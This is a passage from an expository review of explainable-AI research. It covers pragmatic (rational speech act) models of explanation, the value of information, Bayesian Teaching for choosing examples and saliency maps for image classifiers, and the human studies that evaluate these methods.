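If the explanation is equally likely under every answer, its likelihood under each answer equals the average, so the fraction is 1 and the viewer's beliefs don't change. As *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* puts it, a good explanation must be "discriminative".

This explains why the same map of a red bird informed the developer but not the birdwatcher. For the birdwatcher, who was choosing between sparrow and finch, the fraction is 1. The developer was choosing between the bird and the garden feeder. If she thought these equally likely, the map had a probability of 1 given that the program used the bird, and 0.5 overall. The fraction is therefore 2, and her belief that the program used the bird rises from 50% to 100%. The logarithm of the fraction, or pointwise mutual information, is a convenient measure of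 informativeness when $y$ is the truth. In base 2, the developer gained one bit and the birdwatcher gained none.

All the probabilities in this formula must be the viewer's own. A birdwatcher who wrongly believed that finch maps always highlight the beak would treat the all-red bird as evidence for a sparrow, and this would change her beliefs just as real evidence does.

A cue that is equally true of every option may not be equally likely to be chosen for each. Cue 1 is true of every mushroom in the example, so a literal listener learns nothing from it. The pragmatic listener assigns C a probability of 0.63 on the same cue, because a speaker who meant A or B would often have chosen something more specific. That inference would be wrong if a fixed procedure had produced the cue without comparing it with alternatives, as an ordinary attribution method does. Whether people make this mistake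 with machines is an empirical question.

### Informative and useful

An explanation that leaves a perfect reasoner's beliefs unchanged can't improve her decisions. But the more informative of two explanations won't necessarily improve them more.

Suppose mushrooms of classes A and B are edible, C is poisonous, and the program is always right. Eating an edible mushroom is worth 1 to the viewer, eating a poisonous one is worth −10, and leaving it alone is worth 0. With no explanation she leaves it, since eating has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 \approx -2.67$. Now suppose the mushroom belongs to class A. She learns exactly that from cue 3, a gain of 1.58 bits. She learns only that it is A or B from cue 2, taken literally, a gain of 0.58 bits. Either way she knows that it isn't C, so she eats it and gains 1. The two cues are equally useful to someone who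 only needs to tell C from the rest, and cue 2 would be the better choice if the violet cap were harder to see. If A needed longer cooking than B, cue 3 would be more useful.

The same thing happens when one averages over all three classes. Here are three reports that an explainer might give about every mushroom:

| What the viewer learns each time | Average information | Average gain from the decision |
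|---|---|---|
| The exact class | 1.58 bits | 0.67 |
| Whether it is C | 0.92 bits | 0.67 |
| Whether it is A | 0.92 bits | 0.33 |

The last two reports are equally informative, but one is worth twice as much as the other. A viewer who learns only that a mushroom isn't A has to leave it alone, so she misses every B.

Informativeness is still a sensible aim for an explainer that doesn't know what the viewer has to decide. Anyone who knows the exact class can work out either of the cruder reports, so the exact class is at least as useful for every possible decision. But a saliency map can usually show only some of the facts, and a person usually has patience for only some of them, so the explainer must choose which distinctions to leave out.

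Giving the listener a decision supplies the relation that the basic speaker rule lacks. Harding and colleagues take this extension from Sumers and colleagues, who published it in 2023. Let $R(a, w)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ when the world is in state $w$, and let $\pi_{L_0}(a \mid m)$ be the probability that the literal listener takes that action after message $m$. The speaker then values the message by the reward she expects him to get:

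$$U_S(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_{L_0}(a \mid m)\,R(a, w)$$

Replacing informativeness with reward no longer guarantees that the speaker tells the truth. Under the old rule, a false message had a utility of minus infinity because the literal listener would give the truth a probability of zero. Under the new one, a speaker looking at a class B mushroom has no reason to prefer the true cue 2 over the false cue 3, since the viewer will safely eat the mushroom after either. Truthfulness therefore has to be a separate requirement, which some models add. Without it, a heat map that highlighted punctuation whenever the classifier was wrong, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, would count as an excellent explanation.

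### "Because" and the listener's decision

Many useful messages are not explanations, so Harding and colleagues want to say what makes a message an explanation and what makes an explanation good. They begin with an earlier attempt by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in 1980 that people want explanations of facts that surprise them. In his view, explaining a fact to someone means giving them information that would have made it less surprising if they had known it beforehand.

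In an example they adapt from him, Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan, and Bob asks why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome!" is a good answer because Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outdoors. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or already knew where she had been, the same true answer leaves him as puzzled as before.

But a good explanation has to do more than reduce surprise. The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not that men can't get pregnant, would be less surprised after hearing about the pills, even though the pills weren't the reason he didn't become pregnant. Explanations of a classifier could fail in the same way. "This photograph came from a folder of husky pictures" would make the answer "husky" less surprising without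 identifying anything in the photograph that led the classifier to that answer.

Harding and colleagues therefore treat "F because X" as true in a situation only if X is an actual cause of F there. The simplest test for an actual cause is that F would not have happened without X, but when either of two causes would have been enough alone, they count both.

In the tan example, suppose Bob knows that Alice could have got her tan from a tanning salon, from being in Rome while it was sunny, or from both. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon are compatible with the tan. If they are equally probable, Bob starts out 60% sure that Rome was sunny. If Alice says only that she was in Rome, three combinations remain and Bob becomes 67% sure. If she says she is tanned because she was in Rome, only the two combinations in which Rome contributed to the tan remain. Rome was sunny in both, so Bob becomes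 certain that it was sunny, even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

To decide whether a true explanation is a good one, they compare the listener's reward with and without it:

$$\text{Goodness}(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a, w) - \sum_a \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\,R(a, w)$$

Here $\pi_L$ describes how the pragmatic listener acts after the explanation, and $\pi_{\text{Prior}}$ describes how he would have acted on his prior beliefs. The result can be negative, in which case the speaker would have done better to say nothing.

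Their main example concerns a thatched house that burned down in a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them can cause fires. The cause could be thatch alone, drought alone, only the two in combination, or either one by itself, and he thinks these four possibilities are equally likely. His own roof is thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. In reality, a fire requires both thatch and drought. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But only the answer about thatch rules out the possibility in which he should keep his roof, so it is more useful.

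In this example, Alice's choice of answer affects what Bob does only because the model lets listeners choose imperfectly. For Bob, the expected value of keeping the roof is −0.5 before he hears anything, −1 after hearing about the thatch and about −0.33 after hearing about the drought. All three are negative, so a literal listener who always took the best action would replace the roof whatever Alice told him. With a rationality parameter of 1, Bob replaces the roof 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch, 58% after hearing about the drought and 62% if he hears nothing, so the true answer about the drought does him slight harm. With other starting beliefs, Alice's choice could matter even if Bob always took the best action. If he had been 70% sure that only droughts matter, with the rest spread evenly, he would keep the roof after hearing about the drought and replace it after hearing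 about the thatch.

### Where the account departs from Halpern and Pearl

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already combined causal models with a listener's knowledge in 2005. Their definition of an explanation has four conditions: the listener already knows the fact being explained; in every situation the listener considers possible where the cited factor is present, that factor causes the fact; no part of the explanation is superfluous; and the listener doesn't already know that the factor is present. Harding and colleagues keep the first condition and give counterexamples to the other three.

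The burned house is a counterexample to the second. As far as Bob knows, the drought alone might have caused the fire, so the thatch isn't a cause in every situation he considers possible. Alice therefore couldn't cite the thatch under Halpern and Pearl's definition, even if it were the only cause. Harding and colleagues challenge the ban on superfluous parts with an example in which Bob's milk is gone and two roommates, Charlie and Dana, each drank some. Naming either would be enough to explain the loss, but Bob wants to confront whoever did it, so Alice should name both. In their model she names only one if the extra effort of the longer answer outweighs its benefit to him.

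Their counterexample to the last condition uses the pragmatic listener. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason but can't tell whether the birthday is too, so he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time for only a few words and answers, "Because you were late." A literal listener would learn nothing from this. Bob infers that the birthday doesn't matter, because otherwise Alice would have mentioned it, so he apologises only for being late. Her answer works the same way as cue 1 in the mushroom example.

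Similarly, if a saliency map highlights a husky's muzzle, which the viewer already knew the program used, she may conclude that the snow in the background didn't matter. That conclusion is justified only if the explainer would have highlighted the snow had it mattered.

### Explaining without knowing the decision

The speaker often doesn't know what the listener will do with her answer. For such cases, Harding and colleagues substitute a general task called the manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the share of circumstances in which changing it would change whether the fact being explained occurs.

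Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters only when there is a drought, so it scores 0.6, and changing the weather matters only for thatched houses, so it scores 0.1. The speaker should therefore cite the thatch. If either is enough to start a fire, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought, so it scores 0.4, and changing the weather matters only for houses without thatch, so it scores 0.9. In that case the speaker should cite the drought. Psychologists have likewise found that people tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed several causes together, and the ordinary one when any of them would have been enough. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I explain*, varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions and report that people's choices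 of explanation followed the model's predictions.

For an unknown viewer, a saliency map might use a similar default and highlight the part that, if changed, would most often change the program's answer across the pictures the viewer is likely to see. Standard attribution methods apply only to the current picture, so they don't distinguish a feature that matters across all those pictures from one that matters only in this one.

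### Is pragmatics peripheral?

Many philosophers think that this approach studies the wrong thing. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens argues that anyone who wants to know what explanation is must look past how scientists communicate and study the explanatory facts themselves. He grants that philosophers will sometimes discuss conventions of communication, as an astronomer might study how the atmosphere distorts light to see the stars more clearly.

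Harding and colleagues reply by showing that the supposed distortion accounts for the explanatory virtues philosophers have listed, such as citing something the listener didn't know, leaving out what is redundant, and picking the right level of detail. Earlier accounts wrote such virtues into the definition of explanation. In the communication model they follow from a single measure, the listener's gain, and the model also predicts when each virtue should give way. Harding and colleagues illustrate level of detail with a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If a speaker said that it pecked at a target "because it is scarlet", a pragmatic listener would wrongly conclude that it wouldn't peck at other reds, since the speaker could just as easily have said "red".

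They also reinterpret van Fraassen's example of a fatal car accident. They think that the physician, the barrister and the other two all cite parts of one causal story, and that the decision each audience has to make determines which part is worth citing. A physician who saw the crash and is testifying about whether the driver was distracted should therefore leave out the haemorrhage.

This reply is a stronger objection to the word "peripheral" than to Strevens's main point. The model takes the causal facts as given, through the meaning of "because", and the pragmatics only selects among them. Strevens could say that those facts are the explanation and that selecting among them is just a matter of communicating it well. Designers of saliency maps don't need to settle this dispute. A developer can compute how each part of a picture affects each score without knowing anything about the viewer.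 Those effects determine which maps would be faithful, but the explainer still has to decide which of those maps to show.

### Working out what the viewer has wrong

All these calculations need the listener's prior beliefs, which the examples simply stipulate. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, model an explainer who has to infer them. Their Bob asks "why?" when he observes something that his picture of the world made improbable. His question is therefore evidence about what that picture is, and so is his silence about everything that happened earlier. Alice applies Bayes' rule to both and then looks for the statement that would best repair his beliefs:

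$$V(u) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\; p\bigl(e_{t'} \mid r(m, u)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $m$ is a mental model that Bob might have, $r(m,u)$ is that model after he hears $u$, and $e_{t'}$ is what happens at time $t'$. Alice wants Bob to assign high probability to the event he asked about and to later events, with a discount $\gamma$ for those further off. She subtracts from this value a penalty for length and a social penalty for telling Bob things he already knows, which might make him feel patronised.

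Chandra and colleagues tested the model with scenarios set on a small map with two shops, a bank and a cash machine. Alice leads Bob to a shop by a route that may depend on up to four unusual circumstances, such as a closed street or her need for cash. At some point Bob asks why they are going that way. Across 15 such scenarios, 100 people chose which facts Alice should mention. The full model accounted for 88% of the variation in their choices. This fell to 81% when the modelled Alice ignored Bob's future confusion, and to 51% when the model left out the social cost.

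Removing Alice's inference about what Bob believed lowered the fit only from 88% to 86%. That inference is the part of the model that adapts an explanation to a particular person, so the result only weakly supports including it. The simpler version assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual, and the full model also assigns this by far the highest initial probability, so the two will agree in many scenarios. They differed in one where Bob watched Alice turn east without comment and asked only when she turned south. His earlier silence suggested that he already knew one of the shops was closed, and participants preferred to tell him something else, as the full model predicted. The experiment measured what people think would help Bob, but it didn't test whether those explanations help, because nobody received one.

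Chandra and colleagues have also applied the idea to programmers. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text, which surprises even experts. Their tool represents a misconception as a faulty version of the language. When a user asks why a program gave some result, the tool searches for a faulty version that would have given a different result and writes an explanation to correct that misconception. This depends on a precise description of the mistakes people make, which is possible for programming languages, but nobody has a comparable description of what people wrongly believe about an image classifier.

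### What an explanation is worth

Decision theory has its own measure of usefulness, the value of information. Take someone who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the best action. Her expected reward when she sees a signal $V$ before acting is $R_V$, and her reward from the best single action she could take without it is $R_\varnothing$:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s) \mid V=v]\right], \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)], \qquad \Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

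Here $u(a,s)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The gains of 0.67 and 0.33 in the second mushroom table are values of $\Delta$.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this measure to prove that an explanation can't raise the expected reward of a perfect reasoner who already has the input and the program's prediction. The program computes the explanation from those two things, so she could compute it herself. Statisticians call such an explanation a garbling of the information she already has. Anyone who expects an explanation to help a doctor who is looking at the same X-ray is therefore assuming, correctly, that she can't extract everything the X-ray contains.

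The proof covers a viewer who is uncertain about the patient or the photograph, but not one who is uncertain about the program. Suppose two bird classifiers both answer "sparrow" for the same photograph, one because of the bird and the other because of the feeder. Their maps would differ, so even a perfect reasoner who didn't know which classifier she had would learn something from the map. Guo and colleagues include a case of this kind, in which the task is to use features from inside a language model to decide whether it was trained on toxic comments. Three features carried nearly all the available information.

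For decisions about the world, they recommend measuring three quantities in turn. The theoretical value is how much better a perfect reasoner could decide with the input than with only the general odds. It doesn't depend on the explanation, and if it is small, no explanation can help much. The complementary value is how much could still be gained beyond the information already in people's unaided decisions. The behavioural value is how much people's decisions improve when they see the explanation.

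They applied these measures to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, they did little better than someone who knew only the overall odds that a review was deceptive. LIME heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than about 2 points in either direction. The complementary value was close to zero for nearly all of these explanations, so researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without any explanations.

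The first experiment also tested heat maps that highlighted words at random, which raised accuracy by 7 points. The confidence intervals for real and random maps overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10 points, respectively). At least part of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, perhaps from people reading more carefully. An average improvement in decisions is good evidence of usefulness, but it can't show that viewers learned anything from the content of the map.

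If the worth of an explanation lies in what people's decisions don't yet use, an explainer could aim for that directly. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggested drawing attention to signals that the program's predictions already reflect and people's decisions don't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turned this into a method. They reason that any information a person uses must show up in how her decisions vary from case to case. The extra value of a signal $V$ for someone whose decisions are $D$ is then

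$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

In their illustration, a person decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. If she already takes it whenever the sky is cloudy, a report that the sky is cloudy adds nothing for her, no matter how well clouds predict rain, but the temperature might add something.

The explanation method ILIV-SHAP uses Shapley values to show how much each feature contributes to the value that the program's prediction adds to a person's own judgment, rather than to the prediction itself. In an online experiment, people who saw it alongside an ordinary SHAP explanation improved more over their unaided decisions than people who saw SHAP alone or no explanation. Because the first group saw two explanations, the comparison doesn't establish how well ILIV-SHAP would work by itself. The method also requires a record of people's unaided decisions, along with the correct answers, to identify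 what they are missing.

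## Selecting examples and maps for a fixed model of the viewer

An explainer with no record of a person's decisions can test many explanations on a computer program that stands in for the person, then show the person one that worked well. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used this method to explain an image classifier, drawing on a theory of teaching from cognitive science.

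### Teaching by example

In Bayesian Teaching, the explainer is a teacher who wants a learner to reach a particular conclusion and picks examples that make it likely. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate the idea with the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, but a learner who saw the first would probably think the lesson was about the number 2. Their general rule for a teacher who wants to convey a hypothesis $h$ through data $d$ is

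$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

where $T$ stands for the teacher and $L$ for the learner. This is the speaker's rule from the rational speech act model, with examples in place of words and no cost term. Bayesian Teaching sets $\alpha$ to 1, so the teacher picks each set of examples in proportion to how well it works.

For a classifier, the hypothesis is the answer $y^*$ that the classifier gave for a target picture $d^*$, and the data are a few training photographs $\tau$ with their categories:

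$$P_T(\tau \mid y^*, d^*) = \frac{f_L(y^* \mid d^*, \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} f_L(y^* \mid d^*, \tau')}$$

Here $f_L$ is the probability that the modelled viewer gives the classifier's answer after seeing the examples. If three candidate sets produce that answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the teacher picks them 60%, 33% and 7% of the time. The classifier's answer may be wrong. In one trial that Yang and colleagues describe, the classifier labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", so the teacher needed two photographs of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the modelled viewer to answer "flagpole" too.

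The modelled viewer turns every picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features. From the two examples of each category, it estimates where the category is centred, and it assumes a bell-shaped spread around that centre. It then compares how well the target fits the two categories:

$$f_L = \frac{q^*}{q^* + q}$$

where $q^*$ is the target's fit to the examples of the classifier's category and $q$ its fit to those of the alternative. The modelled viewer is therefore a literal listener.

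Each trial had about a hundred billion possible sets of four photographs, but a million were usually enough to cover the full range of $f_L$. Although the formula prescribes proportional sampling, Yang and colleagues chose sets with $f_L$ above 0.8 for their "helpful" trials. For their "random" trials, they spread $f_L$ evenly between 0 and 1, so many of those sets favoured the wrong answer.

### From photographs to pixels

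The same rule can select parts of a single picture. A mask $m$ hides some pixels, and the teacher picks masks in proportion to the probability $g_L(y \mid d, m)$ that the modelled viewer gives answer $y$ to what is still visible in picture $d$. One mask alone could be a poor explanation. If a picture contains seven goldfish, uncovering any one of them may be enough for the answer "goldfish", but the map should show all seven. Yang and colleagues therefore average many random masks, weighting each by its probability of producing the answer:

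$$E[M \mid y, d] \approx \frac{\sum_i m_i\, g_L(y \mid d, m_i)}{\sum_i g_L(y \mid d, m_i)}$$

Take an invented picture with three regions and three equally common masks, where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden.

| Mask | Probability of the answer | Teacher's probability of choosing the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 101 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The first region is visible in masks 110 and 101, so its weight is 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83. The second region gets 0.67 and the third 0.50.

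RISE, the saliency method of Petsiuk and colleagues, instead gives each region the average score over the masks that leave it visible. For the first region this is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75, and the other two regions get 0.60 and 0.45. Each of these values is exactly nine-tenths of the teaching weight. Once a program has scaled the strongest region to full red, the two maps are identical. Bayes' rule explains why:

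$$P(\text{visible} \mid y) = P(y \mid \text{visible}) \times \frac{P(\text{visible})}{P(y)}$$

The left side is the teaching weight, and the first term on the right is the RISE value. The fraction here is 2/3 divided by the average score of 0.6, or about 1.11. It is the same for every region as long as the masks uncover all regions equally often. Yang and colleagues point out this equivalence. Their program differs from RISE in how it draws the random masks. It uses smooth random functions, while RISE enlarges a coarse random grid.

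### Predicting the classifier's answers

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They told 631 online participants that a "robot" classified pictures and sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 photographs, participants guessed which of two categories the robot had chosen, without learning whether they were right. The 15 conditions varied the category names (real names or "Category A" and "Category B"), the examples (none, helpful or random) and the saliency maps (none, coloured, or a version that blurred the unimportant parts).

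The robot was wrong on 100 of the 150 pictures. A viewer who recognised every picture and assumed that the robot would too (the assumption this report calls projection) would predict all its correct answers and none of its errors, for a prediction agreement of 33%. Flipping a coin would give 50%. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the picture and the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps:

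| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Robot's errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Robot's correct answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The people without explanations behaved much like the projecting viewer. Explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's errors and worse at predicting its correct answers, so the overall gain of 5 points depends on the unusually large number of errors. If both effects stayed the same size, they would cancel out for a classifier that was right 64% of the time, and explanations would lower prediction agreement by 4 to 5 points for one that was right 90% of the time.

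Part of the improvement on errors could also come from general suspicion of the robot. If people had ignored the explanations but changed a random 7.5% of their "the robot got it right" guesses, they would have predicted 78.9% of the correct answers, as the second group did. Their score on errors would have risen from 32.5% to 37.6%, a little under half of the observed gain, and it would have risen more if they had first changed their guesses on the pictures they found hardest. None of the 15 conditions used meaningless maps, which would have helped to separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the maps' content. In the experiment with hotel reviews, highlighting random words produced a large part of the benefit of real heat maps.

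### What the maps and the examples each did

The improvement on errors came from the maps. Across all conditions, they multiplied the odds of predicting an error by about 1.5 and cut the odds of predicting a correct answer by more than 40%. Showing examples made no significant difference on average. When the robot was right, helpful examples led to about twice the odds of a correct prediction as "random" ones, but they were not reliably better when it was wrong. Since the "random" sets included misleading ones, bad examples may account for some of this difference.

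Yang and colleagues also checked whether the modelled viewer's probability, $f_L$, predicted how real people would respond to a given set of examples. It did when the robot was right, but it had no predictive value when the robot was wrong. They conclude that their teacher is well calibrated to people, which seems too generous. Someone who projects will already predict most of the robot's correct answers, so she needs explanations mainly for its errors, and for those $f_L$ didn't distinguish good examples from bad ones.

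Participants' predictions also depended on how familiar the categories were, which was measured by having seven raters mark the pairs of categories they could tell apart. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the robot's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. This fits projection, since someone who knows dogs well can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier and may expect the robot to do so too. The maps weakened this pattern. On the picture of the barn, the map highlights a weathervane more than the building, and anyone familiar with barns can see that this is an odd place to look.

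Examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right. Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples gave people a working idea of those categories. If so, much of what participants learned was about dog breeds rather than the classifier. A viewer who gets better at recognising terriers will also agree more often with a classifier that recognises them, even if she learns nothing about how it does so.

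In a second study, 74 people saw a picture with its category and two pairs of examples, and chose the pair they thought had influenced the robot more. They chose the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time and over a misleading one 64% of the time. This tendency was stronger when the categories were unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues call this a preference for helpful examples, but the question was about influence on the robot, and the teacher had selected the pairs for their effect on the modelled viewer. The result does show that examples that work on the modelled viewer look relevant to people slightly more often than chance.

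### A viewer who sees like the classifier

For the examples, the modelled viewer was a ResNet-50 with a new last layer that can learn from a few photographs. The classifier being explained had the same new layer, and the two shared all their learned parameters. For the maps, the modelled viewer was the original ResNet-50, so the score for each mask came directly from a classifier, as in RISE. The equivalence with RISE depends on this choice. If a person looking at the three masked pictures in the earlier example gave the answer with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the region weights would be 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83, the reverse of the order in the original map. A RISE map described as "teaching" is therefore adapted to a person only if its scores reflect how people see.

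Yang and colleagues defend their choice of ResNet-50 because it learned from photographs that people had labelled and predicts such labels well. They also found that people without explanations did better on categories where the classifier was more accurate, which suggests that both find the same categories hard. This is reasonable evidence about averages over categories, but when the classifier mislabels a picture that people find easy, it must be representing that picture differently than they do. To a modelled viewer with the same visual features, the barn already resembles a flagpole, so many sets of examples will lead it to answer "flagpole". A person who sees a barn needs much more persuading, and the teacher cannot detect this from the modelled viewer.

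Three members of the research group later conceded part of this point. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), they write that the earlier model's predictions "only weakly correlate with the human data". They replaced that model with a theory that includes projection. They also showed a new group of participants Bayesian Teaching maps for 89 pictures, about two-thirds of which the classifier had got wrong. Prediction agreement rose by 8 percentage points on average but fell on 33 of the pictures.

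More direct evidence that a classifier makes a poor stand-in comes from Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. They collected judgments about which of two pictures, $x^+$ or $x^-$, looks more like a reference picture $x^r$, and trained a network to classify pictures and match those judgments at the same time. The training minimises

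$$\lambda\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda) \sum \max\bigl(d(x^r, x^+) - d(x^r, x^-) + 1,\ 0\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for classification errors, $d$ is the distance between two pictures in the network's internal description, and $x^+$ is the picture that people judged to be closer. The second penalty disappears once $x^+$ is closer than $x^-$ by at least 1. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights the two aims equally.

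Participants then classified new pictures, using the most similar example from each class as a guide. When the new network chose the examples, people without medical training classified chest X-rays for pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than when an ordinary classifier chose them. In a task of telling butterflies from moths, the new network's examples improved accuracy by 34.8% over the ordinary classifier's and by 17.8% over random ones, so the classifier's examples were worse than random. Participants were judging the pictures rather than predicting a model's output, so these results measure how useful the examples were for that task. They still show that a classifier's measure of similarity can be a poor way to choose examples for people.

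### Teaching or steering

A more humanlike model of the viewer would create another problem. The Bayesian Teaching formula gives high scores to any examples that lead the viewer to the classifier's answer, even if the classifier reached it differently. Liu and colleagues warn that if one network makes the prediction and another, trained only to mimic human vision, finds examples to support it, those examples persuade the viewer without justifying the prediction.

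In one of their simulations, the task was to classify imaginary insects by head and body size, but the simulated person compared only tail length and texture, which had nothing to do with the class. Their network showed this person the most similar insect from the predicted class and the least similar one from the other class, and the person gave the predicted answer every time. When shown the most similar insect from each class instead, the person gave the predicted answer 76% of the time. Bayesian Teaching would give the first pair of examples the highest possible rating, even though the simulated person never looked at the features that decide the class.

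Yang and colleagues' experiment can't rule out steering of this kind, because participants made each prediction about the same picture the teacher had selected examples for, and the teacher had access to the answer. Asking them afterwards about new pictures without explanations would better test whether they had learned how the classifier works. Sharing the classifier's features with the modelled viewer does help here by tying the choice of examples to what the classifier treats as similar. Training one network both to classify pictures and to match similarity judgments, as Liu and colleagues did, may keep that tie and still select examples that people find similar. On the imaginary insects, their network classified every picture correctly and matched 96.8% of the simulated similarity judgments.

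### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, applied Bayesian Teaching to AlbuNet, a program that looks for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in X-rays. AlbuNet estimates a probability of pneumothorax for each pixel, and a final rule with four adjustable numbers turns these probabilities into a yes or no. The modelled viewer used the same rule but fitted its four numbers to only four X-rays: one that AlbuNet had correctly called positive, one it had correctly called negative, one false positive and one false negative. The explainer tried 10,000 such sets for each target X-ray and chose among those that made the modelled viewer almost certain of AlbuNet's answer.

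Seven radiology residents and a medical student saw the four examples with their maps, then the target with its map, and predicted AlbuNet's answer. On average, they were right on 6 of 8 X-rays. AlbuNet misdiagnosed half of the X-rays, so someone who diagnosed all 8 correctly and assumed AlbuNet would agree would have scored 4. Folke and colleagues also found that the predictions tracked AlbuNet's answers even after accounting for each participant's own diagnosis.

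However, nobody made predictions without explanations, and the maps make the result hard to interpret. The maps showed AlbuNet's pixel probabilities, from which it computes its answer, so a radiologist who understood that a large bright patch means "probably pneumothorax" could often read the answer from the target's map and ignore the examples.

A second task tested the examples separately. The participants saw AlbuNet's answer for 16 more X-rays and decided each time whether they would certify AlbuNet for similar images. They did so in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. For half of the X-rays they saw the target's map and the examples, and for the other half only the map. Adding the examples, which were the only thing Bayesian Teaching had selected, made no reliable difference. With eight participants the study could have missed a moderate benefit,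 so it is weak evidence about the method either way.

### Language models as stand-ins

A newer kind of viewer model shares nothing with the classifier. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave versions of five earlier human studies to 14 language models that also accept images, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and compared the results with those of the original participants. They used the models to evaluate finished explanations, not to select new ones, but a model that can reliably stand in for people when evaluating explanations might also be able to select them.

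Kenny and colleagues argue that the stand-in doesn't need to match people's scores, only to rank explanations in the same order, much as two inaccurate thermometers can agree on which room is warmer. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the stand-in's error for it. The order is certain to survive if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In one of the five studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They were right 63.6% of the time after explanations of how different facts would have changed the answer, 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% after neither. A stand-in is sure to rank the first two correctly only if its errors for them differ by less than 2.2 points. In another study, health professionals used explanations to improve a program's training data. The rankings of 12 of the 14 language models tended to agree with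 the human ranking, but only five agreed more strongly than sampling error could explain.

Selecting examples would be harder than this. Kenny and colleagues assume that the explanations they compare differ in kind, whereas a Bayesian teacher has to compare a million sets of four photographs, many of them nearly equal in value. Picking the highest-scoring sets also favours those that the stand-in overrates. The language models received feature attributions as written numbers, so the study doesn't test whether they would interpret a coloured map as a person does. Kenny and colleagues recommend the models as a complement to user testing. For selection, researchers could use a model to discard the worst candidates before testing the rest on people.

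## Training an explainer together with a simulated listener

Testing a million candidate explanations for every picture takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to train a neural network to write good explanations directly, using feedback from a second program that simulates the viewer. Whether real viewers benefit depends largely on where the second program learned what the explanations mean.

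### Captions that pick out a picture

The idea grew out of programs that describe pictures. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built one that played a reference game with people. The program was given two cartoon scenes and had to describe one so that a person looking at both could pick it out. In one example, the scene to be described showed an owl with a hat sitting in a tree, and the other scene had no tree. "The owl is sitting in the tree" therefore identified the right scene, while "the owl is wearing a hat" was true but didn't help.

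The program had two parts, and both learned from ordinary captions that people had written for single scenes. A literal speaker wrote captions for one scene without considering the other. A literal listener estimated which of two scenes a caption described. To describe scene $i$ of the pair $r_1, r_2$, the program drew many captions $d$ from the speaker and kept the one with the highest value of

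$$p_{S_0}(d \mid r_i)^{\lambda}\; p_{L_0}(i \mid d, r_1, r_2)^{1-\lambda}$$

The first factor is the probability that the speaker would write the caption, and the second is the probability that the listener would pick the right scene. People picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method. *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (2017) used the same re-ranking for short phrases describing how two pictures differ, and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 82.6%.

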